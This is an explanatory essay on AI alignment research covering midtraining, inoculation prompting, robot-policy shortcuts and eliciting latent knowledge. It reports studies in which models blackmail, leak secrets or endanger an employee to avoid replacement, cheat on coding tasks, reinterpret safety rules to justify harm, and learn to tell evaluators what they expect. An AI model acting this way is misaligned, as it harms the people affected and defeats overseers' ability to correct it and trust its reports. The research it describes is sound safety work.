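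A model that asks many questions may be asking unnecessary ones, as Gopher did when it asked for the value of 6. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test for data-science agents, therefore measures how often an agent asks questions when a task is ambiguous and how often it asks when the same task is fully specified. Only the difference between the two rates shows whether the agent has detected the ambiguity.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) examined what agents ask simulated users who leave out some of their requirements. These users leave out requirements most often when they want information, and on those tasks only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions asked across all tasks and models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% were unrelated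 to any requirement.

Agents often failed to meet a missing requirement even after asking about it. When searching for information, they met the requirement in 10 of 33 such cases, while agents that received the original, complete request met the same requirements 61% of the time. Asking worked better on tasks that required an action, where agents met 14 of the 20 requirements they had asked about. The simulated users partly explain the failures, because they limited what agents could learn by asking. Agents also asked more often on harder tasks, so comparing all attempts with and without a question would make asking look worse than it is. When the researchers compared attempts at the same task, those with a question did better for four models and worse for five.

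## Teaching a model the reasons behind its demonstrations

An agent can sometimes ask its user what a request meant, but a model in training usually has nobody to ask, so its developers have to explain what they mean in advance. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, are long documents about how each company wants its models to behave, and often why. Developers usually teach such a document by fine-tuning the model on conversations in which an assistant follows it, but those conversations also fit many rules the developers didn't intend. Midtraining, which is training on extra documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning, lets developers explain the conversations before the model sees them.

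### Two meanings for the same cheeses

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this on a deliberately ambiguous set of demonstrations. In each conversation, an assistant expressed a preference between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Somebody who values affordable things would have these preferences, but so would somebody who values American things, or somebody who just likes those cheeses. The experiment had four steps:

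1. The researchers wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences. One explained them by affordability and the other by American values.
2. They generated a varied collection of documents discussing each specification, and trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on each collection.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same cheese conversations.
4. They tested both copies on subjects that had nothing to do with cheese.

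The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper and more accessible art, transport and fashion. The copy with the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

As with the old bird names, the conversations fit both rules equally well, so which one the model learns depends on how likely each rule was before this training. Pretraining set those odds for the bird names, but here the developers chose documents to shift them.

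There is a duller explanation, which is that reading many documents in favour of American values makes a model more pro-American with or without the cheese. Li and colleagues found that models with only the documents showed the intended value less than models that also had the conversations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured the difference more strictly. If *T* is how often a model shows the value, the quantity of interest is:

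[*T*(documents and cheese) − *T*(documents only)] − [*T*(cheese only) − *T*(neither)]

The first bracket is what the cheese conversations add after the documents, and the second is what they add without the documents. The result is above zero if the documents change what the model learns from the conversations.

Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the result was 0.16 for American values and −0.04 for affordability, while for Mistral's Nemo it was 0.01 and 0.20. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Explaining the cheese demonstrations seems to change what some models learn from them, but not reliably.

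### Agents that find out they may be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and reads messages indicating that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't trust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were short and didn't involve tools, so the tests were well out of distribution.

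The table shows the percentage of tests in which the model took a harmful action. The "retest" columns show Baines and colleagues' measurements of the original models. In the conversations, the assistant reasoned in writing before answering.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5 retest | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3 retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
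| Documents, then conversations | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5, but most of the improvement in Qwen3 came from the written reasoning. In the retest, the documents lowered Qwen3's figure by only another three points. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations to 80,000, Qwen3 got close to zero without any documents. Documents therefore work partly as a substitute for more demonstrations. Models that had them needed 10 to 60 times less conversation data for a similar result.

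To test whether the explanations mattered, Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One had only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules instead, to match the length of the explained version. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but they differed more in their effect on what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explained values. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

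### Refusals with and without reasons

Developers can also put the reasons into the demonstrations themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime, and it took them 22% of the time on average.

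They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced very similar temptations and never gave in. The rate fell only to 15%. In many of these transcripts, the assistant ignored the opportunity and kept working, which fits both "avoid harming people" and "do the assigned task and nothing else".

Next, they generated new responses to the same kind of temptation with an extra instruction in the prompt. The version that worked best told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and respect society's rules. The assistant still refused every time, but now it also tended to discuss its ethical obligations. They removed the instruction before training. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and training on a set nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%.

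In another dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant itself was not tempted and took no action. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as training on the largest dataset, which had 85 million tokens of refusals with reasons. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of misaligned behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass tests about blackmail.

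These results support the view that an action alone is too little evidence of the rule behind it. However, a model trained on written reasons also learns the behaviour of writing them. Claude may have acted better in the tests because it had picked up the habit of listing ethical considerations before acting, whether or not it had learned what its trainers intended. Testing the model without letting it write anything before it acts would help to distinguish these explanations.

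The quality of the advice evidently mattered a great deal too, and including reasons was not enough. As a last step in preparing the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, the rate was 19%, almost as bad as with no extra training, even though the prompt used to generate the unrevised responses already encouraged following the constitution.

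Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. The stories included the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and they were not about blackmail. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

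Anthropic has used these techniques on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on these tests. The techniques did not stop Claude Opus 4.7 from later attacking a real company during a security exercise. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that they would, and say a model could still learn to cheat if its training environments rewarded cheating.

### A charter and 164 contrary examples

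Baines and colleagues designed their main experiment to test when midtraining stops working. A model plays a clerk who assigns crews to trading runs in an invented sea-trading world. The clerk could either hire the cheapest crew or follow the Charter, a set of rules that doesn't involve price. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough for the run, has completed fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The clerk then picks the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, using further rules to break ties.

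The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow one of these rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules lead to the same crew, and tested it on cases where they lead to different crews. After training on Charter documents, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time, and after training on profit documents, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The effect is the same as in the cheese experiment but much stronger.

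Then they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the Charter to hire the cheapest crew. The model with Charter documents now followed the Charter only 13% of the time. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect, reducing the other model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

The 164 examples had removed the ambiguity, so the drop from 90% to 13% is less alarming than it looks. Hiring the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 examples, while the Charter fits only the other 8,028. Suppose that when the two rules require different crews, a clerk who follows the Charter hires the cheapest one by mistake 5% of the time, and a clerk who follows profit hires it 95% of the time. Each of the 164 examples then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 19, and together they multiply the odds by a number with 210 digits, which would overwhelm any reasonable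 prior. A small share of clear examples had a similarly large effect on the CoinRun agents.

The result still matters in practice, because real training data contain mistakes and developers would want a model to recognise them. Explaining the intended rule offers some protection. When Baines and colleagues added 2% contrary examples to the training data of the Qwen2.5-based email agent, harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents. With 20% contrary examples, the midtrained model was as bad as one with only ordinary instruction tuning.

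### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Other results in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* are harder to dismiss because the later training did not contradict the documents. The Charter has seven clauses that can decide which crew gets a run. In one experiment, the documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples needed only five. The examples were therefore consistent with following either the whole Charter or just those five clauses, and the documents should have made the model more likely to learn to follow all seven.

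The Charter documents only weakly led the models to follow the two undemonstrated clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed them 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, the rates were 37% and 26%. Many of the documents contained worked examples of clerks applying these two clauses. When the researchers replaced these examples with general descriptions, the gains shrank, so part of the apparent effect of explanation came from additional demonstrations.

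The researchers found a similar problem with "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They described eight of its rules in documents, then fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on a thousand programs that demonstrated four of the rules and did not need the other four. In tests, the model's use of the other four fell from about 75% before fine-tuning to 50% afterwards.

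Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. The researchers rewarded another Gemma model for choosing the right crew in cases where the right crew under the Charter was also the most profitable. After ordinary fine-tuning on these cases, the model with Charter documents followed the Charter 34% more often than a model without them. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8%, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the Charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

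Even after training on the 164 contrary examples, GLM-4.5-Air's responses discussed and endorsed the Charter about as often as before, and still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. A developer who checked the training by asking the model about its motives would have seen little change.

### Rewards that work against the reasons

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, directly tested whether giving a model reasons for its rules helps the rules survive later training. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, three constitutions with the same five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. One constitution gave no reasons. Another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. For example, it said that the model should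 avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, this difference had disappeared. The three constitutions made little difference to how harmful the models became or to their results on other tests.

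In 92% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning argued that its rules did not cover the request, and models with a value behind their rules argued this about as often as the other models. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that explained values reduce policy misuse, but Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the harmful answers that these arguments led to, and Li and colleagues' training did not reward misuse.

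The reasons also differed in kind. Li and colleagues' explanations dealt with the situations in which an agent might go wrong, while a concern for America's reputation gives a model a motive for avoiding harm but hardly helps it decide what counts as harmful. The experiment shows that a model given a reason for a rule can remain just as willing to argue its way around it. It is too early to conclude that reasons in general make no difference, especially since the researchers trained only one model on each constitution.

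### Stories without a specification

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an earlier and larger experiment with disappointing results. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that misbehave in similar situations, and gave a third no extra documents. Each collection contained about 340 million tokens. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not in safety.

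On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without the documents. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. In tests where the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

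These documents were mostly fictional scenarios, written as stories, news reports, lectures and film plots. They included the AI's reasons for its choice, but they did not explain what OpenAI wanted from this model, and no later demonstrations put them into practice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that stories about AI are unlikely to help much on their own, but weak evidence about whether it helps to teach a model a specification and the reasons behind it. OpenAI lists teaching a model its own specification among the options it had not tried.

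### Changing what an example means

Inoculation prompting explains each example as the model sees it, by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt. Developers remove the instruction when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. With no instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals.

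The penalty used in training may explain this. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering an English question in Spanish. A Spanish example then has a −log π penalty of 6.9, and training changes the model considerably to reduce it. If the instruction to answer in Spanish raises that chance to 99%, the penalty is only 0.01 and the model has almost nothing left to learn about Spanish. The instruction does not mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation, and it is supported by their finding that prompts that did not describe the unwanted behaviour had little effect.

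Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on a surface cue. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews on data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and other reviews always had low ones. They then tested it with the pairing reversed, as in a crossed test. Training with an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance restored most of the accuracy lost because of the cue. Instructions that named the wrong concept worked much less well, so here the developers had to know what the cue was.

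Small changes in wording can also matter. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts prevented much of this, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction far less effective.

The computer security class in the insecure-code experiment was already a kind of inoculation, since it stopped the flawed code from causing emergent misalignment, or broad misbehaviour. The notes on quality and mistakes in π0.7's training data serve a similar purpose for clumsy robot demonstrations. But the unwanted behaviour may still appear in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on the security-class version behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when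 a prompt had an educational framing similar to the one in training. The effect was less clear in GPT-4o.

### Why the results differ

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. This training also made the model misbehave in other ways. A prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented the wider misbehaviour, but training the model on about 56,000 documents with a similar message, which presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws, did not. The model trained on these documents spoke well of cheating and defended this view in debates, but it ended up more misaligned than a model that had cheated without being given any explanation.

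Documents did work when they created a new connection. Jose and Stastny trained the same model on documents linking cheating with a preference for judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it judged actions by their consequences more often when answering moral questions. They suggest that pretraining had not connected the two but had already connected cheating with being bad, and that a comparatively small set of documents could not break that existing connection. This would also help explain why midtraining worked well for the invented Charter when the examples were ambiguous.

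In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) combined documents with prompts. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that introduced an invented word for a special mode in which AIs may behave unsafely, then put this word in the prompt while fine-tuning the model on risky advice. When the word was later left out of the prompt, training on the documents had reduced risky advice from 49% to 21% and other misbehaviour from 41% to 17%. The same prompt had no effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents, so the model had learned the word's meaning from them. However, an ordinary inoculation prompt worked at least as well, and the results did not replicate reliably in a smaller and a larger model.

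Much of the remaining disagreement comes from whether the later training supports the explanation, conflicts with it, or does neither. When the examples fit two rules equally well, as with the cheeses and the Charter, documents can determine which rule the model learns. They don't when examples or rewards clearly favour another rule. Claude's improvements survived reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas Khursheed and colleagues rewarded behaviour that conflicted with the documents.

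Training on documents also seems to work poorly without demonstrations that apply them. In Li and colleagues' email tests, models trained only on the documents took harmful actions far more often than models also trained on the conversations. OpenAI's experiment used only documents, followed by a great deal of other training. Its use of fiction is a less convincing explanation of its result, because Kutasov and colleagues found that 14 million tokens of fictional stories significantly reduced misbehaviour when only general chat training followed.

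None of this explains why the Charter lost influence under reinforcement learning, when the rewards fitted both rules, or why models so often ignored the two clauses that nobody had demonstrated. The Charter may have lost influence because hiring the cheapest crew is an easier policy to find by trial and error than applying seven clauses in the right order. Baines and colleagues expect that leading companies have better methods than the public ones used in the study, which is possible but hard for outsiders to check. A more useful comparison would keep the model and documents fixed, and vary only whether the later training uses examples or rewards and how many of the clauses it covers.

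## Knowing what is meant and acting on it

GLM-4.5-Air continued to endorse the Charter after training had taught it to hire the cheapest crew. Saying that a system "understands" its task can therefore mean that it represents the intended meaning, so that something inside it changes reliably with what the person meant. It can also mean that the system reports this meaning when asked, or that the representation governs what the system does.

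Representing information, reporting it and acting on it need separate tests. To check whether a network represents a piece of information, researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the network's internal activity. To test reporting, they ask the system questions. Neither test shows that the information affects behaviour. To test that, researchers have to change or block the information inside the network and see whether the system acts differently, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze-solving mouse.

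### Reading the target from a robot that ignores it

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found robot policies that represent an instruction without following it. They kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another visible object within reach. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models (FastWAM and LingBot-VA), which also learn to predict video. The table shows which object the robot went for.

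| Policy | Object named in the new instruction | Object from the original instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Probes on the two VLAs nevertheless identified the newly named object almost perfectly. Language also affected the policies' behavior. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success on the original tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%.

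The probes are weaker evidence of understanding than they may seem. They read the network's activity at the instruction's words, so a network that only preserved the word "butter" would pass. A high score shows that the network still encodes the name after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the network could connect the name to an object on the table.

Jiang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning reorganised this activity in π0.5. Before fine-tuning, instructions that named the same object produced similar activity in different scenes. Afterwards, activity in the middle layers depended mostly on the scene. This is consistent with the robots' behaviour, but Jiang and colleagues say it does not establish the cause.

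### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to identifying a cause. It used a LIBERO-PRO test that swaps the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction, and it recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training. π0.5 usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

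The policies' errors had different causes. When the researchers kept the scene the same but requested a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the place that the scene's original task required. Zhang and colleagues call this a scene shortcut. π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to the place where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes. They call this an instruction shortcut. Here the words do affect where the arm goes, but they send it to a familiar place instead of helping the robot find the object.

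This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 kept going for the scene's original object. The groups used different sets of requests and may have trained the model differently. The two shortcuts also produce the same behavior whenever the scene's original object is in the requested object's usual place.

Zhang and colleagues examined π0.5's attention to find out whether the model could locate a moved object at all. This kind of network splits an image into patches and an instruction into tokens, and its attention weights determine how much information each of these takes from the others. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, attention from the bottle's name to the patches now showing it rose from 0% to 30%. Attention shifted similarly in PaliGemma, the image-and-text model underlying all three π policies, but not in π0 or π0-FAST. The difference existed before fine-tuning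 on LIBERO.

Attention to the right object does not show that the arm uses the information. In π0.5, an instruction can affect the arm by two routes:

- Through the image: the image patches take in information from the instruction, and the part of the network that produces movements then reads the patches.
- Directly: the part that produces movements reads the instruction itself.

The researchers blocked one route at a time, leaving the image and the instruction unchanged. If π0.5 located the object but never used the result, blocking the route through the image would make no difference. If the direct route was steering the arm towards the old place, blocking it would help.

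They also used a stricter count for this experiment. In two of the five tasks, the moved object was where another task's target had been in training, so a shortcut could have led the gripper to it by chance. Excluding those cases lowered the starting figure from 42 to 29.

| Route blocked | Moved object reached, out of 200 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

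π0.5 therefore does use what it sees to guide the arm, but the direct route often overrides it. In π0, whose attention did not follow the moved objects, neither block produced any correct reaches.

In familiar scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials when the direct route was blocked. The robot in the red and blue blocks example could have learned any one of several rules, but π0.5 seems to have learned two at once, "go to the butter" and "go to where the butter usually is". Both rules fitted every demonstration, so training would have done little to weaken either.

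### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Even with the direct route blocked, the robot missed the moved object in 136 of 200 trials. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a correction, Pathway-Separated Guidance, that also strengthens the route through the image. At each step of removing noise from a movement, π0.5 predicts a change *v*. The correction recalculates this prediction with each route blocked and subtracts the result from *v*. This gives the contribution of the route through the image, *v*_g, and that of the direct route, *v*_d. The program then replaces *v* with:

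*v* + *a* *v*_g − *b* *v*_d

The researchers set *a* to 5 and *b* to 1. For illustration, let positive numbers mean movement towards the object and negative numbers movement towards its old place:

1. The policy normally predicts −2.
2. With the route through the image blocked, it predicts −3, so *v*_g is −2 − (−3) = 1.
3. With the direct route blocked, it predicts 1, so *v*_d is −2 − 1 = −3.
4. The corrected prediction is −2 + 5 × 1 − (−3) = 6, and the arm heads for the object.

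The correction raised task success on LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, and the share of trials in which the gripper first closed on the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%. Success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers did not retrain the policy or give it the objects' positions, so π0.5 must already have had much of the ability it needed.

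An existing method amplifies the whole instruction by comparing the policy's predictions with and without it, but this doesn't work as well. In the illustration, if the policy predicted 0 without an instruction, the instruction's total effect would be −2, and amplifying it would push the arm further towards the old place. With the alphabet soup, this method reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50. The gripper usually closed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

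Pathway-Separated Guidance did not help with every object. The name "BBQ sauce" drew little attention to the right bottle, so the correction had little to amplify. A robot that goes to an object's old place may therefore or may not have located the object. Distance also mattered. For objects moved more than 30 cm, the correction raised the rate of correct reaches from 24% to 50%, while pushing the arm toward the object's actual position instead raised it to 81%.

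Zhang and colleagues chose *a* and *b* using some of the starting positions they later included in the evaluation. This may inflate the results slightly, but it is unlikely to explain an improvement this large.

### The case that understanding is enough

Some researchers are optimistic about language models because they think that the necessary understanding is already there and training only has to connect it to behaviour. Their argument is roughly this:

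1. Capable models understand what people mean.
2. Training can easily select a concept that a model already has.
3. With reasonably good training, models will therefore come to do what people mean.

John Wentworth set out an early version in *Alignment By Default* (2020), but gave it only about a 10% chance of working. Later proponents are more confident. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), argues that models learn what is good and bad during pretraining and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) similarly holds that later training selects among norms the model has already learned from human text.

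*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey their intentions to a computer, which they could not do ten years ago, and that this makes alignment tractable but not solved. In one of its examples, a child asks a language model where to find the farm that the family dog went to. The model works out that it should tell the child to ask their parents.

Garriga-Alonso discusses an experiment in which a trading agent based on ChatGPT made an illegal trade using inside information under pressure from its managers. The agent almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged it. He concludes that the agent had been trying to do what its managers seemed to want. However, he also says that models that cheat on their training tasks know at the time that they are doing wrong. If he is right, their understanding was not enough to prevent the cheating.

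The fine-tuning experiments with insecure code and old bird names support the second premise, since training can evidently select a familiar concept easily. This is only partly reassuring, because the selected concept may not be the one the developers had in mind.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger answered an older version of the optimistic argument in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Its narrator asks a superintelligent machine to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The machine was clever enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and it bore him no ill will, but its goal did not depend on what he meant.

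Bensinger argues that developers can't simply program a machine to do what people mean, because they have to specify its goal at the start, when it is too simple to understand that instruction. They have to use a rougher substitute instead. The system may later become clever enough to recognize that its developers wanted something else, but it will still evaluate any change to its goal by the goal it already has, so this discovery gives it no reason to change.

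Language models weaken this argument because they learn a great deal about what people mean during pretraining, before developers train them to behave in any particular way. Developers can use that understanding when they teach a model what to do, but they still have to make sure the model learns to act on it during training.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) separates the problem of specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the problem of making an AI care about those judgments. Barnett argues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Bensinger, used to consider both problems hard. He thinks GPT-4 showed that specifying the function was easier than they had expected, because the model usually did what users intended and could tell good outcomes from bad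 ones. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares as evidence of what MIRI used to think. In *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future models to fail dramatically on such a task.

Others at MIRI have stressed the problem of making an AI care. In a 2024 note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his earlier essay about a wish-granting device, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the issue was what an AI wants, not what it can understand. Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalise better than alignment. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* agrees, and denies that the main obstacle is AIs misunderstanding what their supervisors want.

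One reason to expect this is that training corrects incompetence more reliably than it corrects a wrong goal. In CoinRun, an agent that jumped badly lost reward whether it was heading for the coin or the wall, while a skilled agent could head for the wall without losing reward until somebody moved the coin.

Evolution provides another argument. In its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI pointed out that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not turn against contraception. Understanding the process that produced them does not give them a motive to serve its "purpose". In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said that natural selection could not make reproductive fitness a motive for our ancestors because they had no concept of it, whereas AIs will plausibly already have the concepts that developers want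 them to act on.

This is a good reply to the comparison with evolution, but π0.5 shows its limits. The policy retained the ability to find a named object. Training connected both that ability and a shortcut to the arm, and the shortcut usually determined what the arm did. When a model has the intended concept, that concept is a strong candidate for what training selects, but it may not be the only one.

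A robot arm provides limited evidence about language models, but Claude Mythos 5 showed a similar gap in its security exercise, when it carried on despite evidence which fresh copies of the model tended to interpret correctly. Garriga-Alonso wrote before Anthropic disclosed that incident, and the incident makes his confidence harder to share.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A capable language model may be able to predict both what is true and what people will believe. In most training examples, the two lead to the same answer. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. The aim is to train an AI to report what it knows, even about things its questioners can't observe.

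Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its camera images and laser measurements to a person who can't interpret the laser data. Suppose the drone approaches a wall painted to look like an open road. The laser measurements reveal the wall, but the person sees only a road and asks whether the way is clear. The system could have learned either of two rules for answering:

- An honest system gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model of the world and everything it observes. It says that the way is blocked.
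- An evaluation simulator gives the answer that the person judging it would consider most probable. It says that the way is clear.

If people could see every obstacle in the training examples, both systems would have given the same answers and earned the same rewards.

An honest answer can be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on an assistant's mistaken offside judgement and repeats it. But they prove that honest answers and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough evidence to settle the question. Developers can then encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers, provided they can tell which answers are correct. Occasional random mistakes in their judgements need not prevent this, because a system can't learn to predict them.

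The impossibility theorem that rules out a guarantee of honesty makes three main assumptions:

1. The system earns reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator is always right during training but would make mistakes in some other situation.
3. The training method is indifferent between systems that are equally capable in the training situations.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. This conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, which real training methods may not satisfy.

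In another way, the theorem makes the problem easier than it may be in practice. It assumes that the developers and the AI describe the world using the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. A very advanced system might use concepts that do not correspond to human ones, which would make it unclear what counts as an honest answer to a human question.

A training method can avoid the theorem's conclusion if something makes it favour honesty. An honest system only has to report what it has already worked out, while a simulator also has to work out what a person would believe. This difference could make honesty easier to learn, but it may not for a language model, because pretraining on human writing gives the model a great deal of practice at predicting what people would say.

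Developers could also use interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to provide feedback during training, as Friedl and colleagues suggest. The experiment with π0.5 shows why this might help, since blocking each route separated two rules that led to the same behaviour in familiar scenes. But Zhang and colleagues could check which route led to the right place because they knew where the objects were. Developers could not make that check for a question that nobody could answer.

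Researchers can still run a crossed test if they know something that the evaluator doesn't. For example, they could put a subtle fault in a program, confirm that the evaluator misses it, and ask the model whether the program works. An honest model that detected the fault would answer no, while an evaluation simulator would answer yes. This only tests faults that people know how to create, so a model could pass and still give the evaluator's answer about something no human understands.

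The problem also limits what follows from Barnett's argument. He asks whether a model can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and considers a higher standard unreasonable. An evaluation simulator trained on people's judgements could meet his standard while repeating their mistakes. Such a simulator may be good enough for filling a cauldron, but not for the drone, because its operator needs to know about the wall.

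## Why a convincing performance can hide a misunderstanding

As long as the drone's operator could see every obstacle, months of questioning would not reveal whether the system was honest or an evaluation simulator. A performance is evidence of understanding only if a system that had misunderstood would probably have performed differently.

### What a perfect score is worth

Suppose a robot has learned either the intended rule or a rival one, and the two lead to different actions in 2% of the situations it might meet. If a tester picks situations at random, each trial has a 98% chance of being one where both rules lead to the same action. The chance that all of the first 100 trials are like this is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. The tester needs 149 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one situation that separates the rules.

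A robot with the rival rule therefore gets a perfect score on 100 trials 13% of the time. If a robot with the intended rule always gets a perfect score, then by Bayes' rule, seeing one multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by 1/0.13, or about 7.5. If the two rules were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the intended rule rises to 88%. But networks often favour the simpler rule, and if the rival was nine times as likely beforehand, the probability of the intended rule is only 46%.

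Real robots also drop things, whatever rule they have learned. If a robot fumbles 5% of its trials, it will fail about 5 times in 100 with the intended rule and about 7 with the rival. The same robot's results could easily vary that much from one set of 100 trials to the next. Ten trials chosen from the 2% where the rules disagree would show which one the robot had learned, because a robot with the rival rule would fail them all.

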